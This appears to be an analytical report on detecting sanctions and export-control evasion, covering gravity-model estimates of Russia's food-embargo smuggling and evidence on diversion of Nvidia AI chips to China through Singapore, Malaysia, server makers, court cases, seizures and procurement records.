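Freight, tariffs and paperwork raise the price of i's goods in j by a factor tᵢⱼ, so a value of 1.2 means a 20% increase. The effect on sales depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between countries' goods when relative prices change. Other things equal, these costs multiply sales by tᵢⱼ<sup>1−σ</sup>. If σ is 5, a 20% price increase multiplies sales by 1.2<sup>−4</sup>, or about 0.48.

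Other things are rarely equal, because buyers compare suppliers. A 20% cost does little harm to German pumps in Turkey if every rival faces 40%. The model therefore divides the cost between two countries by two averages, the multilateral resistance terms. Pⱼ summarizes how costly it is for the importer to buy from all its suppliers, including its own factories. Πᵢ summarizes how costly it is for the exporter to reach all its markets, including its home market. The result is the structural gravity equation:

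*Xᵢⱼ = (Yᵢ × Eⱼ ÷ Y) × (tᵢⱼ ÷ (Πᵢ × Pⱼ))<sup>1−σ</sup>*

Xᵢⱼ is the value of trade from i to j. The resistance terms come from bookkeeping: a country's sales to all markets must add up to its output, and its purchases from all suppliers must add up to its spending. Those two conditions give

*Πᵢ<sup>1−σ</sup> = sum over all importers j of (tᵢⱼ ÷ Pⱼ)<sup>1−σ</sup> × Eⱼ ÷ Y*

*Pⱼ<sup>1−σ</sup> = sum over all exporters i of (tᵢⱼ ÷ Πᵢ)<sup>1−σ</sup> × Yᵢ ÷ Y*

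Each Π depends on every P and each P depends on every Π, so closing a single route can change them all, and a computer has to solve for them together.

### What happens when one route closes

Suppose three countries, Maker, Hub and Target, each make $90 million worth of machines and spend $90 million on machines, and trade costs nothing. Each country therefore buys $30 million worth from each of the three, itself included. Now Maker bans sales to Target, and everyone obeys.

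| Flow ($ million) | Before the ban | Partial prediction | Conditional general equilibrium | Full general equilibrium (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker to itself | 30 | 30 | 45 | 36.5 |
| Maker to Hub | 30 | 30 | 45 | 41.9 |
| Maker to Target | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub to Target | 30 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Target to Hub | 30 | 30 | 22.5 | 24.1 |

The partial prediction changes only trade on the banned route. It leaves Maker with $30 million of unsold machines and Target with $30 million of unspent money, so it can't show where trade ends up.

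The conditional prediction lets the resistance terms adjust while holding each country's output and spending fixed, so Maker has to sell $90 million in two markets and Target has to buy $90 million from two suppliers. Maker's sales to Hub and Hub's sales to Target both rise by half. That pattern would suggest transshipment to anyone looking for it, even though no machine has gone from Maker to Target.

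In full general equilibrium, prices and incomes change too. Maker has lost a customer, so its prices and income fall by about 13% relative to the other two countries', and its sales to Hub settle at about $42 million.

If customs records showed $50 million on each leg, a comparison with the years before the ban would suggest $20 million of evasion, but the excess over the conditional prediction would be only $5 million.

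Simpler regressions can deal with part of this problem if they choose the comparison group carefully. Ito noticed that comparing European exports to a friendly country with European exports everywhere else can make the friendly country's growth look too large, because "everywhere else" includes the collapsed sales to Russia. Ito therefore also ran the regressions without Russia. In the example, Maker's sales to Hub and its sales at home both rise by half under the conditional prediction, so comparing those two correctly shows no excess. Adding the lost sales to Target to the comparison would create a false excess.

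*Collateral Damage* (Crozet and Hinz, 2016) used monthly trade data from 78 countries to estimate what exports to Russia would have been without the conflict over Ukraine that began in 2014. Its full general-equilibrium estimate of the loss was $60.2 billion up to mid-2015, with EU countries bearing 76.7%, or about $46 billion. Only a small part of the loss was in foods that Russia had banned. Based on French company records, disrupted trade finance appeared to explain the rest better than consumer boycotts or the perceived risk of dealing with Russia.

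A model that blocks only the banned trade will leave out the payment problems and predict too much lawful trade with Russia. If evasion is then measured as trade above the prediction, some smuggling can go uncounted.

### Estimating the model when many flows are zero

Most countries sell most products to only some of the others, so trade data contain many zeros. A log regression drops these zeros, although they contain information. For instance, Sierra Leone exported no apples to Belarus before 2014, which is a good reason to doubt the shipments that later appeared in Belarusian records.

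Gravity studies therefore usually use Poisson regression, which predicts the value of trade itself:

*expected trade = exp(exporter–year effect + importer–year effect + β × measures of trade cost)*

The exponential is always positive but can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a prediction of $500 is compatible with a recorded zero. The exporter–year effect stands in for output and outward resistance, and the importer–year effect for spending and inward resistance, so researchers can estimate β without observing the resistance terms. When they simulate closing a route, they have to solve for those terms again, because the estimated effects reflect the original set of routes.

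*Measuring and Understanding Unexplained Trade* (Phillips and Ahmad, 2026), a US International Trade Commission working paper, estimates gravity equations for 14 manufacturing sectors and more than 200 countries. In electronics for 2010–2022, doubling the distance between two countries is associated with about 26% less trade, and a free trade agreement with about 27% more. The regressions include each country's domestic sales because a firm that loses a foreign market may sell more at home.

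### Russia's food embargo

The 2014 embargo, which Lukaszuk studied with separate tests for each channel, is also the best-known case for estimating smuggling with a gravity model. *Russian counter-sanctions and smuggling* (Tyazhelnikov and Romalis, 2024) used a structural gravity model with many sectors to predict trade after the embargo, and compared the predictions with actual trade. Phillips and Ahmad give the comparison year as 2015. The paper's keywords include "conditional general equilibrium", so the predictions probably resemble the fourth column of the table above, in which trade adjusts to the closed routes but output and spending stay fixed.

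Actual trade systematically exceeded predictions for the country-product combinations that served as smuggling channels, especially banned goods entering through third countries such as Belarus. Tyazhelnikov and Romalis estimate that the smuggled quantity was about 11–17% of pre-embargo trade.

Where the model under-predicts trade is stronger evidence of evasion than the total shortfall, because most causes of under-prediction have nothing to do with whether Russia banned a food or whether a country lies on a convenient route. PONARS Eurasia also reports trade along those routes, describing Belarus as quickly becoming a primary hub, with Norwegian salmon arriving through the Faroe Islands and Greenland and other products through Serbia and Turkey.

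Lukaszuk's estimate is lower, at 8.56% of the trade that the embargo eliminated. The higher estimate is a share of all trade before the embargo, which was probably larger than the trade the embargo eliminated, because a falling rouble would have reduced Russian imports anyway. The gap between the estimates would therefore be wider on a common base.

False declarations of origin, which Lukaszuk's main figure leaves out, may explain some of the gap. A gravity model would predict almost no apple exports from Ecuador to Belarus, so nearly all recorded shipments would count as excess, whether or not the apples were really Polish. The gravity estimate falls between the main figure and the 19% that results from counting the whole rise in Belarus's net imports.

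Cheptea estimated in *Russian Food Embargo and the Lost Trade* that the ban cost EU exporters an average of €125 million a month, and 11–17% of that is €14–21 million. The smuggling that Tyazhelnikov and Romalis found was probably larger, because their percentages apply to all trade before the embargo, and the embargo also covered countries outside the EU.

Belarus had lawful ways to sell more food to Russia. The Ukrainian Week's *A “Smuggler Hub” or Honest Work?* describes Belarusian companies giving up their home market to export, or processing imported food. A gravity model with the right elasticity accounts for the shift from home sales to exports, as when Hub sells more to Target in the example. Processing is harder to account for. Unless the model links the milk and cheese sectors, both milk imports and cheese exports can look excessive.

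Comparing a country's exports with its production can help identify transshipment. The Faroe Islands farm their own salmon, which Russia had not banned, so their sales to Russia should have risen once Norway's stopped. But if their total salmon exports exceeded what their farms could supply, some of the fish must have come from elsewhere.

The method can't detect smuggling that is missing from customs records, and The Ukrainian Week suggests that smuggled food usually is. Partly recorded smuggling can also be hard to detect. If a researcher calculates Belarus's spending on apples from its incomplete export records, apples smuggled out of the country will be counted as bought by Belarusians, and the model will predict large imports. Recorded imports will then exceed the prediction by less, even with the same amount of smuggling.

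### Adding up the excesses

Random errors can look like a large amount of smuggling if researchers add up only the positive ones. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 trade flows at $10 million each, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2 million, and there is no smuggling. About half of the flows will exceed their predictions, by about $800 million in total, or 8% of all trade. Counting only the 100 largest excesses still gives about $350 million.

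So an excess of 11% is hard to interpret without knowing how much excess the same procedure finds where there is no smuggling. Researchers can repeat the procedure for foods that Russia didn't ban, for countries with no route to Russia, or for a year before the embargo, and subtract the result. A fixed cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Phillips and Ahmad adopted a criterion from Tyazhelnikov and Romalis that flags the countries with the highest and lowest 10% of residuals (the differences between actual and predicted trade), but some countries will always be in the top tenth, even if nobody is smuggling.

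Residuals can reflect much besides evasion, as Phillips and Ahmad's results show. In 2022 the United States imported far more from Canada and Mexico than the model predicted, and Russia exported more than predicted to Germany, France and Italy. Long-established supply chains and pipelines are more likely explanations than smuggling. Fixed effects for each pair of countries would have removed the influence of such lasting ties, but the paper omits them because they would also have absorbed distance, shared borders and common languages. For a ban with a known starting date, including them is usually better, because the residual then measures a change in the pair's trade.

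Changes in unexplained trade are ambiguous too. After the tariffs of 2018, unexplained US imports from China fell while those from Vietnam and Cambodia rose, as did unexplained Chinese exports to both countries. Phillips and Ahmad consider this suggestive of rerouting and find weaker evidence for Canada and Mexico, where only unexplained imports from China grew. Yet for metals, the residual for US imports from Vietnam had been almost as large as the imports themselves since 2010, so the model was evidently missing something about that trade well before the tariffs. Factories that moved from China to Vietnam and kept buying Chinese parts would also raise both Chinese exports to Vietnam and US imports from Vietnam.

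In a Poisson regression with importer–year effects, the errors for all US purchases in a sector and year, including purchases from American producers, must add up to zero. A few large flows can therefore be above their predictions while many small ones are below. So the typical US import flow can be below its prediction even if the United States receives large amounts of transshipped goods overall, although the working paper also takes the low typical flow as a sign that it does not.

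The paper's second-stage result also doesn't settle how common evasion is. In 13 of the 14 sectors, unexplained trade in 2010–2022 was lower when one country in a pair was under full trade sanctions and the other was not, and Phillips and Ahmad infer that evasion is limited or at least not widespread. But the first stage has no measure of sanctions, so trade that stopped because of them shows up as a shortfall. An average over some 200 partners can also easily be negative even if three or four of them are busy transshipment hubs.

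A gravity model can fit trade well overall and still predict small flows poorly. The 28 regressions explain more than 90% of the variation in trade, but much of that fit comes from big countries and domestic sales. By 2010, the median flow's shortfall was about three times as large as the median flow. The countries with the largest unexplained share of trade were all small islands, such as the Marshall Islands and Tokelau, even though the equations contain a term for islands. A model of world trade is therefore least reliable for a hub the size of the Faroes.

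### Why AI servers are hard to fit into the model

Controlled technology has long been hard to study with gravity models. Crozet and Hinz left out the specialized goods that Western governments had banned from export to Russia. They considered trade in these goods too "granular", meaning that it consists of a few irregular transactions. Phillips and Ahmad use an electronics sector that is much broader than AI chips, from a source that divides all manufacturing into only 118 industries. Their data end in 2022, the year the chip controls began. A finer model would need each country's domestic sales of AI servers as well as its trade in them, but production statistics rarely use customs codes.

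Having few exporters causes a more basic problem. Suppose a small hub normally buys 950 servers from Taiwan and 50 from other countries, and smugglers then bring in 500 more from Taiwan. The importer–year effect rises to match the new total of 1,500. If Taiwan's predicted share stays at 95%, the model predicts 1,425 Taiwanese servers, compared with an actual 1,450. Only 25 of the 500 smuggled servers appear as excess, and none would if Taiwan were the only supplier.

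A researcher can avoid this by predicting the hub's spending from outside information instead of letting the model fit it. Population and income are a reasonable start for predicting spending on food, but they are nearly useless for AI servers, because that spending depends on whether someone decides to build a large data centre in the hub, and Malaysia's population did not change much between 2023 and 2025.

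The model also cannot use trade from before the controls to estimate how easily servers move from Taiwan to Malaysia. It needs a period of ordinary trade between the two, but in early 2023 that trade was still tiny, and many of the products that later dominated it did not yet exist. The model could use distance and language instead, but they would not distinguish Malaysia very well from neighbours that built far fewer data centres.

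The model's bookkeeping is still useful for judging one lawful explanation. When China cannot buy a chip, the maker can sell it to someone else, so other countries' imports should rise even without any Chinese customer behind them. With a fixed supply spread in proportion among the remaining buyers, their purchases rise by a factor of

*1 ÷ (1 − China's share without the controls)*

If China would have bought 20% of the chips, redirecting them would give other countries 25% more. Even if China's share would have been 50%, other countries' purchases would only double. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia more than quadrupled in the year to March 2025, so chips freed up by the ban on China could explain only a modest part of that growth. Most of it must come from growth in total supply, new data centres in Malaysia (including those that rent to Chinese companies) or diversion. Separating these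 requires figures on how many chips the makers sold and where their customers installed them.

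## What chipmakers' revenue figures show

Nvidia's accounts are an obvious source of sales figures, because the company knows how much it sold and whom it charged. But each sale has at least four places attached to it: where the seller sends the invoice, where it ships the goods, where the buyer has its headquarters, and where the chips eventually run. These can be in four different countries. For example, the Singapore subsidiary of an American cloud company might pay for chips that Nvidia ships to a server factory in Taiwan, with the finished servers going to a data centre in Malaysia.

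American accounting rules require companies to report material revenue by country and to explain how they assign sales to countries, but let them choose the method. Nvidia used the customer's billing address until 2025 and has since used the location of the customer's headquarters, neither of which shows where the chips are.

### Why Singapore attracted suspicion

According to Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, which ended in late January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, of its $130.5 billion in revenue. That was more than the revenue billed to Taiwan ($20.6 billion) or to China including Hong Kong ($17.1 billion).

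Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue had already raised questions in 2023. Data Center Dynamics noted that Singapore accounted for 15% of revenue in one quarter, or about $600 per resident, compared with $60 in the United States. The growth also looked suspicious, because revenue billed to Singapore rose tenfold between fiscal 2023, when the chip controls began, and fiscal 2025, while Nvidia's total revenue rose less than fivefold. Fortune (2025) reported that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful AI model in January 2025, officials in Washington looked into whether the company had obtained chips through Singapore.

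Nvidia responded that its filings list "bill to" locations, not "ship to" locations (*NVIDIA clarifies Singapore revenue not indicative of China diversion*, 2025). According to the annual report, customers use Singapore to centralize their invoicing, and the products almost always go elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of total revenue (less than about $2.6 billion). NBC Miami (2025) put them at about $473 million, but that is 2% of the revenue billed to Singapore, not of Nvidia's total.

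Singapore's government gave a similar account. In *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), the trade minister Tan See Leng told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore represented less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Most of these products went to large companies and the government. In follow-up answers (*Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025), Tan compared this share with the 22% of revenue billed to Singapore between August and October 2024. That is about $7.7 billion of invoices and less than $0.4 billion of deliveries. The ministers added that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would act against companies that used deception to evade them.

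These figures make it very unlikely that most of the chips billed to Singapore passed through it. They don't rule out diversion, because a company in Singapore can order chips for delivery to Malaysia and have someone forward them to China from there.

Nvidia later reported, in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to April 2025, that more than 99% of the revenue from controlled data-centre processors billed to Singapore came from orders by US-based customers. It repeated this for the first half of fiscal 2026, when it billed $19.2 billion to Singapore in total. Even if all of that had been for controlled processors, other customers would have ordered less than $192 million worth, or about 6,400 chips at $30,000 each. Front companies in Singapore therefore can't have bought large numbers of controlled chips directly from Nvidia in those six months, unless Nvidia mistook them for American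 customers. But American server makers also count as US-based customers, and their own buyers may be anywhere.

### The switch to headquarters

In its report for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia began assigning revenue to the country of the customer's headquarters. It said this gave a better picture of where its revenue came from, because billing addresses often reflected centralized invoicing. The table no longer listed Singapore, and Nvidia dropped the notes on shipments there and on American customers.

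The change removed two notes that had helped outsiders interpret the old Singapore figure, and the new table has no equivalent. The blogger kakashiii111 called the change an accounting trick to make the smuggling problem vanish in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*. That is partly unfair, because the old figure never measured shipments.

The change also allows a useful comparison, because Nvidia recalculated its revenue for earlier years on the new basis. For fiscal 2025 the two versions are as follows:

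| Fiscal 2025 revenue ($ billion) | By billing address | By headquarters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | In "Other" | |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | |
| Singapore and Other together | 31.6 | 4.4 | −27.2 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 0 |

Companies headquartered in Singapore now fall under "Other", which covers all the remaining countries and totals only $4.4 billion. At least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore must therefore have come from companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China. This supports Nvidia's description of Singapore as mainly an invoicing address. The figures don't show how much of the $19.3 billion came from Chinese companies.

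### What the extra $8 billion for China can contain

China's revenue is $7.9 billion higher by headquarters than by billing address. The difference is a net figure:

*difference = sales to Chinese companies billed outside China − sales to foreign companies billed in China*

If the Chinese and Hong Kong subsidiaries of foreign companies bought $2 billion of products, for example, Chinese companies must have bought $9.9 billion through addresses outside China and Hong Kong.

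Some of the chips in those purchases probably went to China openly. A Chinese internet company could have its Singapore subsidiary pay for H20s, the weaker chips that Nvidia was then allowed to sell in China, and have them shipped to Shanghai or to a data centre in Malaysia. Neither required a licence until April 2025, when a licence became necessary for sales of H20s to China and to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

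The difference between the two figures for China rose and fell roughly with H20 sales:

| Period | China by billing address ($ billion) | China by headquarters ($ billion) | Difference ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 17.1 | 25.0 | 7.9 |
| Quarter to April 2025 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The difference was small in fiscal 2024, before the H20 went on sale in volume, and shrank again once the licence requirement took effect. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025. In the next quarter it sold none to customers based in China, though it sold about $650 million of them to an unrestricted customer elsewhere. Revenue billed to China fell by only $2.8 billion between the two quarters. Unless other sales billed to China rose by almost $2 billion, Nvidia must have billed some of the earlier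 H20s elsewhere. Lawful H20 sales therefore probably explain a good part of the difference, although Chinese companies may have cut other purchases at the same time.

Chinese companies bought much more than H20s. In the quarter to April 2025, companies with headquarters in China accounted for $9.7 billion of Nvidia's revenue, of which about $5.1 billion came from products other than H20s. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that all products outside data centres, including gaming cards, workstations and car computers, brought in $4.95 billion worldwide in that quarter. Even if Chinese companies had bought all of these, they would still have spent more than $0.1 billion on data-centre equipment other than H20s. The real amount was probably much higher, since people in other countries buy gaming cards too.

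That equipment could include networking gear, or parts for servers that a Chinese manufacturer such as Lenovo sells to customers abroad, but the filings don't break it down. Wccftech also points out that several makers of gaming cards, such as Zotac, operate in Singapore. If Nvidia treats such a company as having its headquarters in Hong Kong, the company's purchases move from Singapore to China in the new table, even if the cards end up in European shops.

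Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia after H20 sales largely stopped. They accounted for $3.0 billion of its revenue in the quarter to October 2025, when H20 sales were insignificant according to Nvidia, and $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026. In the later quarter, Nvidia shipped no Hopper-generation data-centre chips, which include the H100, H200 and H20, to China. It had received licences to sell small numbers of H200s there, but had not yet earned revenue from them.

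The $7.9 billion difference could include some smuggled chips, because a Chinese company might have bought chips under its own name for a foreign data centre and then moved them to China without permission. But the difference is neither an upper nor a lower limit on smuggling. It leaves out any buyer that concealed its Chinese ownership, and lawful sales could account for all of it.

### What a front company does to the figures

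A front company conceals the real buyer, and its effect on Nvidia's accounts depends on whether it buys from Nvidia or from a middleman. The table compares an open purchase by a Chinese company with two smuggling schemes. In the first scheme, a Singaporean front company buys chips from Nvidia, has them delivered to Malaysia and sends them on to China. In the second, the front company buys finished servers from an American company that assembles them in Taiwan.

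| Where Nvidia's sale belongs | Chinese company buys H20s for Malaysia in 2024, paying through Singapore | Front company buys from Nvidia | Front company buys from an American server maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| By billing address | Singapore | Singapore | United States |
| By shipping destination | Malaysia | Malaysia | Taiwan |
| By headquarters | China | Singapore, under "Other" | United States |
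| By place of use | Malaysia | China | China |

Sorting revenue by headquarters puts the lawful purchase under China and both smuggling schemes elsewhere. Sorting it by billing address makes the lawful purchase and the first scheme look identical. Shipping destinations would show that the chips in the first scheme went to Malaysia, but for the second scheme they would show only the shipment to the Taiwanese factory.

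The second scheme is harder to detect because Nvidia sells much of its output to what it calls direct customers, including server makers and distributors, which then supply the end users. In the quarter to October 2025, four direct customers accounted for 61% of its revenue. A letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee cites charges that people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, conspired to export about $510 million of servers to China. Nvidia's sales to Supermicro count as American in a table sorted by customers' headquarters.

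Nvidia has published one estimate of where its end customers are based. In fiscal 2026, it attributed 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese companies to end customers based in the United States and Europe. Its total revenue from Taiwanese companies was $42.3 billion. If nearly all of that was for data centres, roughly $10 billion came from end customers based elsewhere. That includes lawful buyers in Taiwan, Japan and the Gulf as well as any front companies in South-East Asia. The 76% may also include sales of chips that were later diverted, since a front company can have an American address.

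Server makers are one step closer to the user, so accounts showing large sales to Malaysia, for example, could identify the next country on the route. But server makers might, like chipmakers, sort sales by billing address, and regional totals that mix AI servers with ordinary ones would not reveal the number of controlled chips. Distributors' accounts have the same weakness, and often combine chips with many other products. Adding up revenue along the chain would count the same chip several times, at a higher price each time. Individual invoices and delivery records would be far more useful, but companies rarely publish them.

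### Which figures would help

The most useful disclosure would be how many chips of each model went to each country and how many were installed at each site. Middlemen's markups would not distort unit counts, and the installation counts would fill the largest gap in the hub's accounts.

Nvidia could not produce all these figures from its own shipping records. When it sends chips to a factory in Taiwan, the server maker would have to report where the finished servers went. Someone would also have to check the installed counts, since a smuggler can report servers as installed when they have already left. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites shows that such checks are possible, but a single visit doesn't prevent the owner from moving the servers afterwards.

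Companies have commercial reasons to keep this information private. Competitors could estimate prices by dividing revenue by the number of chips, and rivals of a cloud company could see how much computing capacity it was building. Governments may not have the figures either. When a member of parliament asked in 2026 for the value of high-end AI chips made in Singapore, the Ministry of Trade and Industry replied that companies do not disclose product-specific data.

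Closer tracking can also create legal risk for the seller. US export law penalizes companies that make a sale knowing it will lead to a violation, so a chipmaker that discovers a suspicious customer may have to give up the revenue or risk prosecution. A seller that never looks beyond its direct customers is less likely to face that choice, although deliberately ignoring warning signs is no defence.

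Publishing only national totals, perhaps a year late, would protect most of the commercially sensitive information while giving researchers a figure to compare with customs data. But where one company buys most of a country's AI chips, even the national total would reveal roughly how many it bought.

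## Court cases, seizures, contracts and market listings

Trade statistics and Nvidia's accounts are totals, so they cannot show where particular chips ended up. Criminal charges, seizures, purchase contracts and sellers' advertisements concern specific goods, often with named firms and dates. But each of these sources covers only part of all diversion, and that part is not a random sample.

| Evidence | How a case enters the sample | What outsiders learn | What often stays unknown |
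|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | Investigators hear of a scheme and prosecutors think they can prove it | Firms, dates, dollar values | How much reached China |
| Seizures | Customs officers inspect the right cargo | Number and value of servers | The final buyer |
| Public contracts | A public institution buys chips and publishes the paperwork | Buyer, supplier, chip model | When the chips entered China |
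| Advertisements | A seller looks for customers | Number of sellers, asking prices | Whether the seller has any chips |
| Shipment records | A country's records are available and name the chip | Sender, receiver, value | What happened after the last recorded journey |

### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. They allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary in South-East Asia that passed them on to China. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The case does not name Supermicro or any of its other executives, and an internal investigation is under way.

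The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the intermediary allegedly received, and the amount that reached China is less clear. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors expressly place only $510 million worth of servers in China in the indictment, all from April and May 2025. But prosecutors also allege that the intermediary had no capacity to store or use so many servers, and that most of those it ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its model that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted there.

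Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 16,000. The indictment can therefore support a count of about 16,000, 40,000 or 80,000 chips, depending on whether one uses the $510 million expressly stated, half of the $2.5 billion or all of it.

### Smaller cases and failed orders

Other American cases are much smaller. Prosecutors in Florida told a court that one scheme sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. They also alleged two further attempts, which law enforcement stopped, involving ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

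Some large sums in court papers are for deals that never happened. Gerut describes a case in which US authorities accuse three people of ordering 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them allegedly with controlled chips. The supplier's compliance checks blocked the sale. The three then allegedly tried to order another 500 servers with controlled chips, which also failed. The two orders add up to 1,100 controlled servers, but none were leaked through them. The orders are still evidence of demand, and the intended customers may have found chips elsewhere.

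Total fines are an even worse measure of AI chip smuggling. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026, but $252 million of that concerned chipmaking equipment and $95 million concerned chip-design technology.

Very little of the known diversion rests on a conviction or a guilty plea. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, published in April 2026, contains about 157,000 chips. Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed account for 83% of them, and neither entry rested on a conviction at the time of publication. The evidence that 1,776 H100s reached China in a case involving the company Hao Global does come from a plea deal, but those chips make up about 1% of the list.

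### Fraud charges in Singapore

Prosecutors in Singapore have charged five people and six companies over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the servers, made by Dell and Supermicro, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. The latest charges, in November 2026, concern 917 servers that two companies allegedly acquired from Aperia International in 41 transactions (*Nvidia chips fraud*, AsiaOne, 2026).

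If each server held eight chips, the 917 servers would contain 7,336 chips. Epoch AI lists about 10,000 chips for Aperia, which is what $250 million would buy at $25,000 a chip. Both figures can be right, since Aperia may have sold servers to other customers. But a count based on a dollar value depends heavily on the assumed price. At $35,000 a chip, the same $250 million would buy about 7,100.

The charges are for fraud, false representation, fraudulent trading and money laundering. Convictions could prove that someone lied when buying the servers, or profited from the lie, without proving that the servers reached China. In March 2025, Singapore's home affairs minister said their final destination after Malaysia might be unknown.

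News reports differ on how the case began. AsiaOne, citing the minister, reports that Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, which did not come from a foreign government. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, writes that the case came to light after the US inquiry into DeepSeek's chips. Both may have played a part. Either way, the discovery depended partly on luck, because it came after an informant stepped forward or a possible buyer suddenly became famous.

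### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is under suspicion because it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The imports cost at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per processor, so the missing 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion. Epoch AI believes around 80% of the missing processors are B200s, so it counts them as 111,000 H100 equivalents. If they were all H100s, the figure would be 50,000.

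American officials have investigated Megaspeed for at least two years. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) summarizes a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected a site with Singaporean law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

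On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars the company from buying American semiconductors without a licence (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The department cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Bot Mutiny found no criminal charges against Megaspeed. Commerce also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

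Megaspeed says that it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It also says that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. Nvidia told Gerut, in a statement about smuggling in general, that its partners must comply strictly with the rules, that its own checks have led to prosecutions, and that it does not service diverted systems.

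The census could resolve much of the uncertainty if the law firm matches the serial number of each imported chip to an installed machine or a documented sale. A new total alone would be less useful, because the two counts may cover different periods. The import figure runs to November 2025, so if Nvidia visited some sites earlier, chips that arrived afterwards would appear to be missing even if they were in the right data centre.

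Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating. In November 2026, Singapore's home affairs ministry said a former controller of Megaspeed was among the people it had investigated over possible offences in Singapore, and the prime minister said inquiries were continuing. Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix. The ministry was checking with customs whether the companies had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

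Malaysian police have been investigating the wider allegations since April 2025. *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the home minister described a complex investigation into whether Malaysia was a transit hub and whether local companies acted as proxies, but announced no finding. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that a deputy minister told parliament days later that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports. Any export declarations for the missing chips would give customs a declared destination to check. If customs finds none, the chips that entered Malaysia should still be there, and Megaspeed should be able to produce them.

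### Two seizures at one airport

Malaysian customs has intercepted two large consignments of servers at Kuala Lumpur's international airport. On 5 June 2026, officers found 72 servers worth RM52.9 million in the free trade zone, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October they found 30 more, worth about RM50 million ($12.2 million).

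The June servers were worth about RM735,000 each and the October servers about RM1.67 million each, or roughly $180,000 and $407,000 at the October exchange rate. The later servers probably contained newer chips or more of them, unless customs valued the two shipments differently. If each server held eight chips, the two seizures would total 816 chips.

The chips in the 102 seized servers should not count as leakage, since customs stopped them. Officials said only that the servers were bound for another Asian country, so the intended buyer is uncertain. The seizures are also a poor guide to how much gets through. The value of Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 alone could have bought 7,500 servers, and the 102 seized equal just over 1% of that number. Customs may have caught anywhere from a tiny to a large share of the illicit flow, and a rise in seizures could simply mean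 more inspections.

The two finds are also not independent. Fortune reports that customs believes the October shipment is linked to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June. Both consignments also passed through the same zone of the same airport. They may reveal a lot about one group and one route, but they are weak evidence of how many other groups exist or which routes those groups prefer.

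### Chips in university contracts

C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government procurement records from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 for chips that had already reached China. Universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. The purchases took place in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing.

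Some of the individual documents are stronger evidence than others. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives four examples:

| Institution | Goods | What the document establishes |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Four A100s | An awarded contract for restricted AI chips |
| Shanghai Maritime University | Two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards | A tender, with no contract awarded yet |
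| Peking University Health Science Centre | Nvidia networking equipment, with storage and a Huawei server | An awarded contract for controlled equipment that connects chips |
| Minzu University of China | A facial-recognition server | An awarded contract, but C4ADS names no chip |

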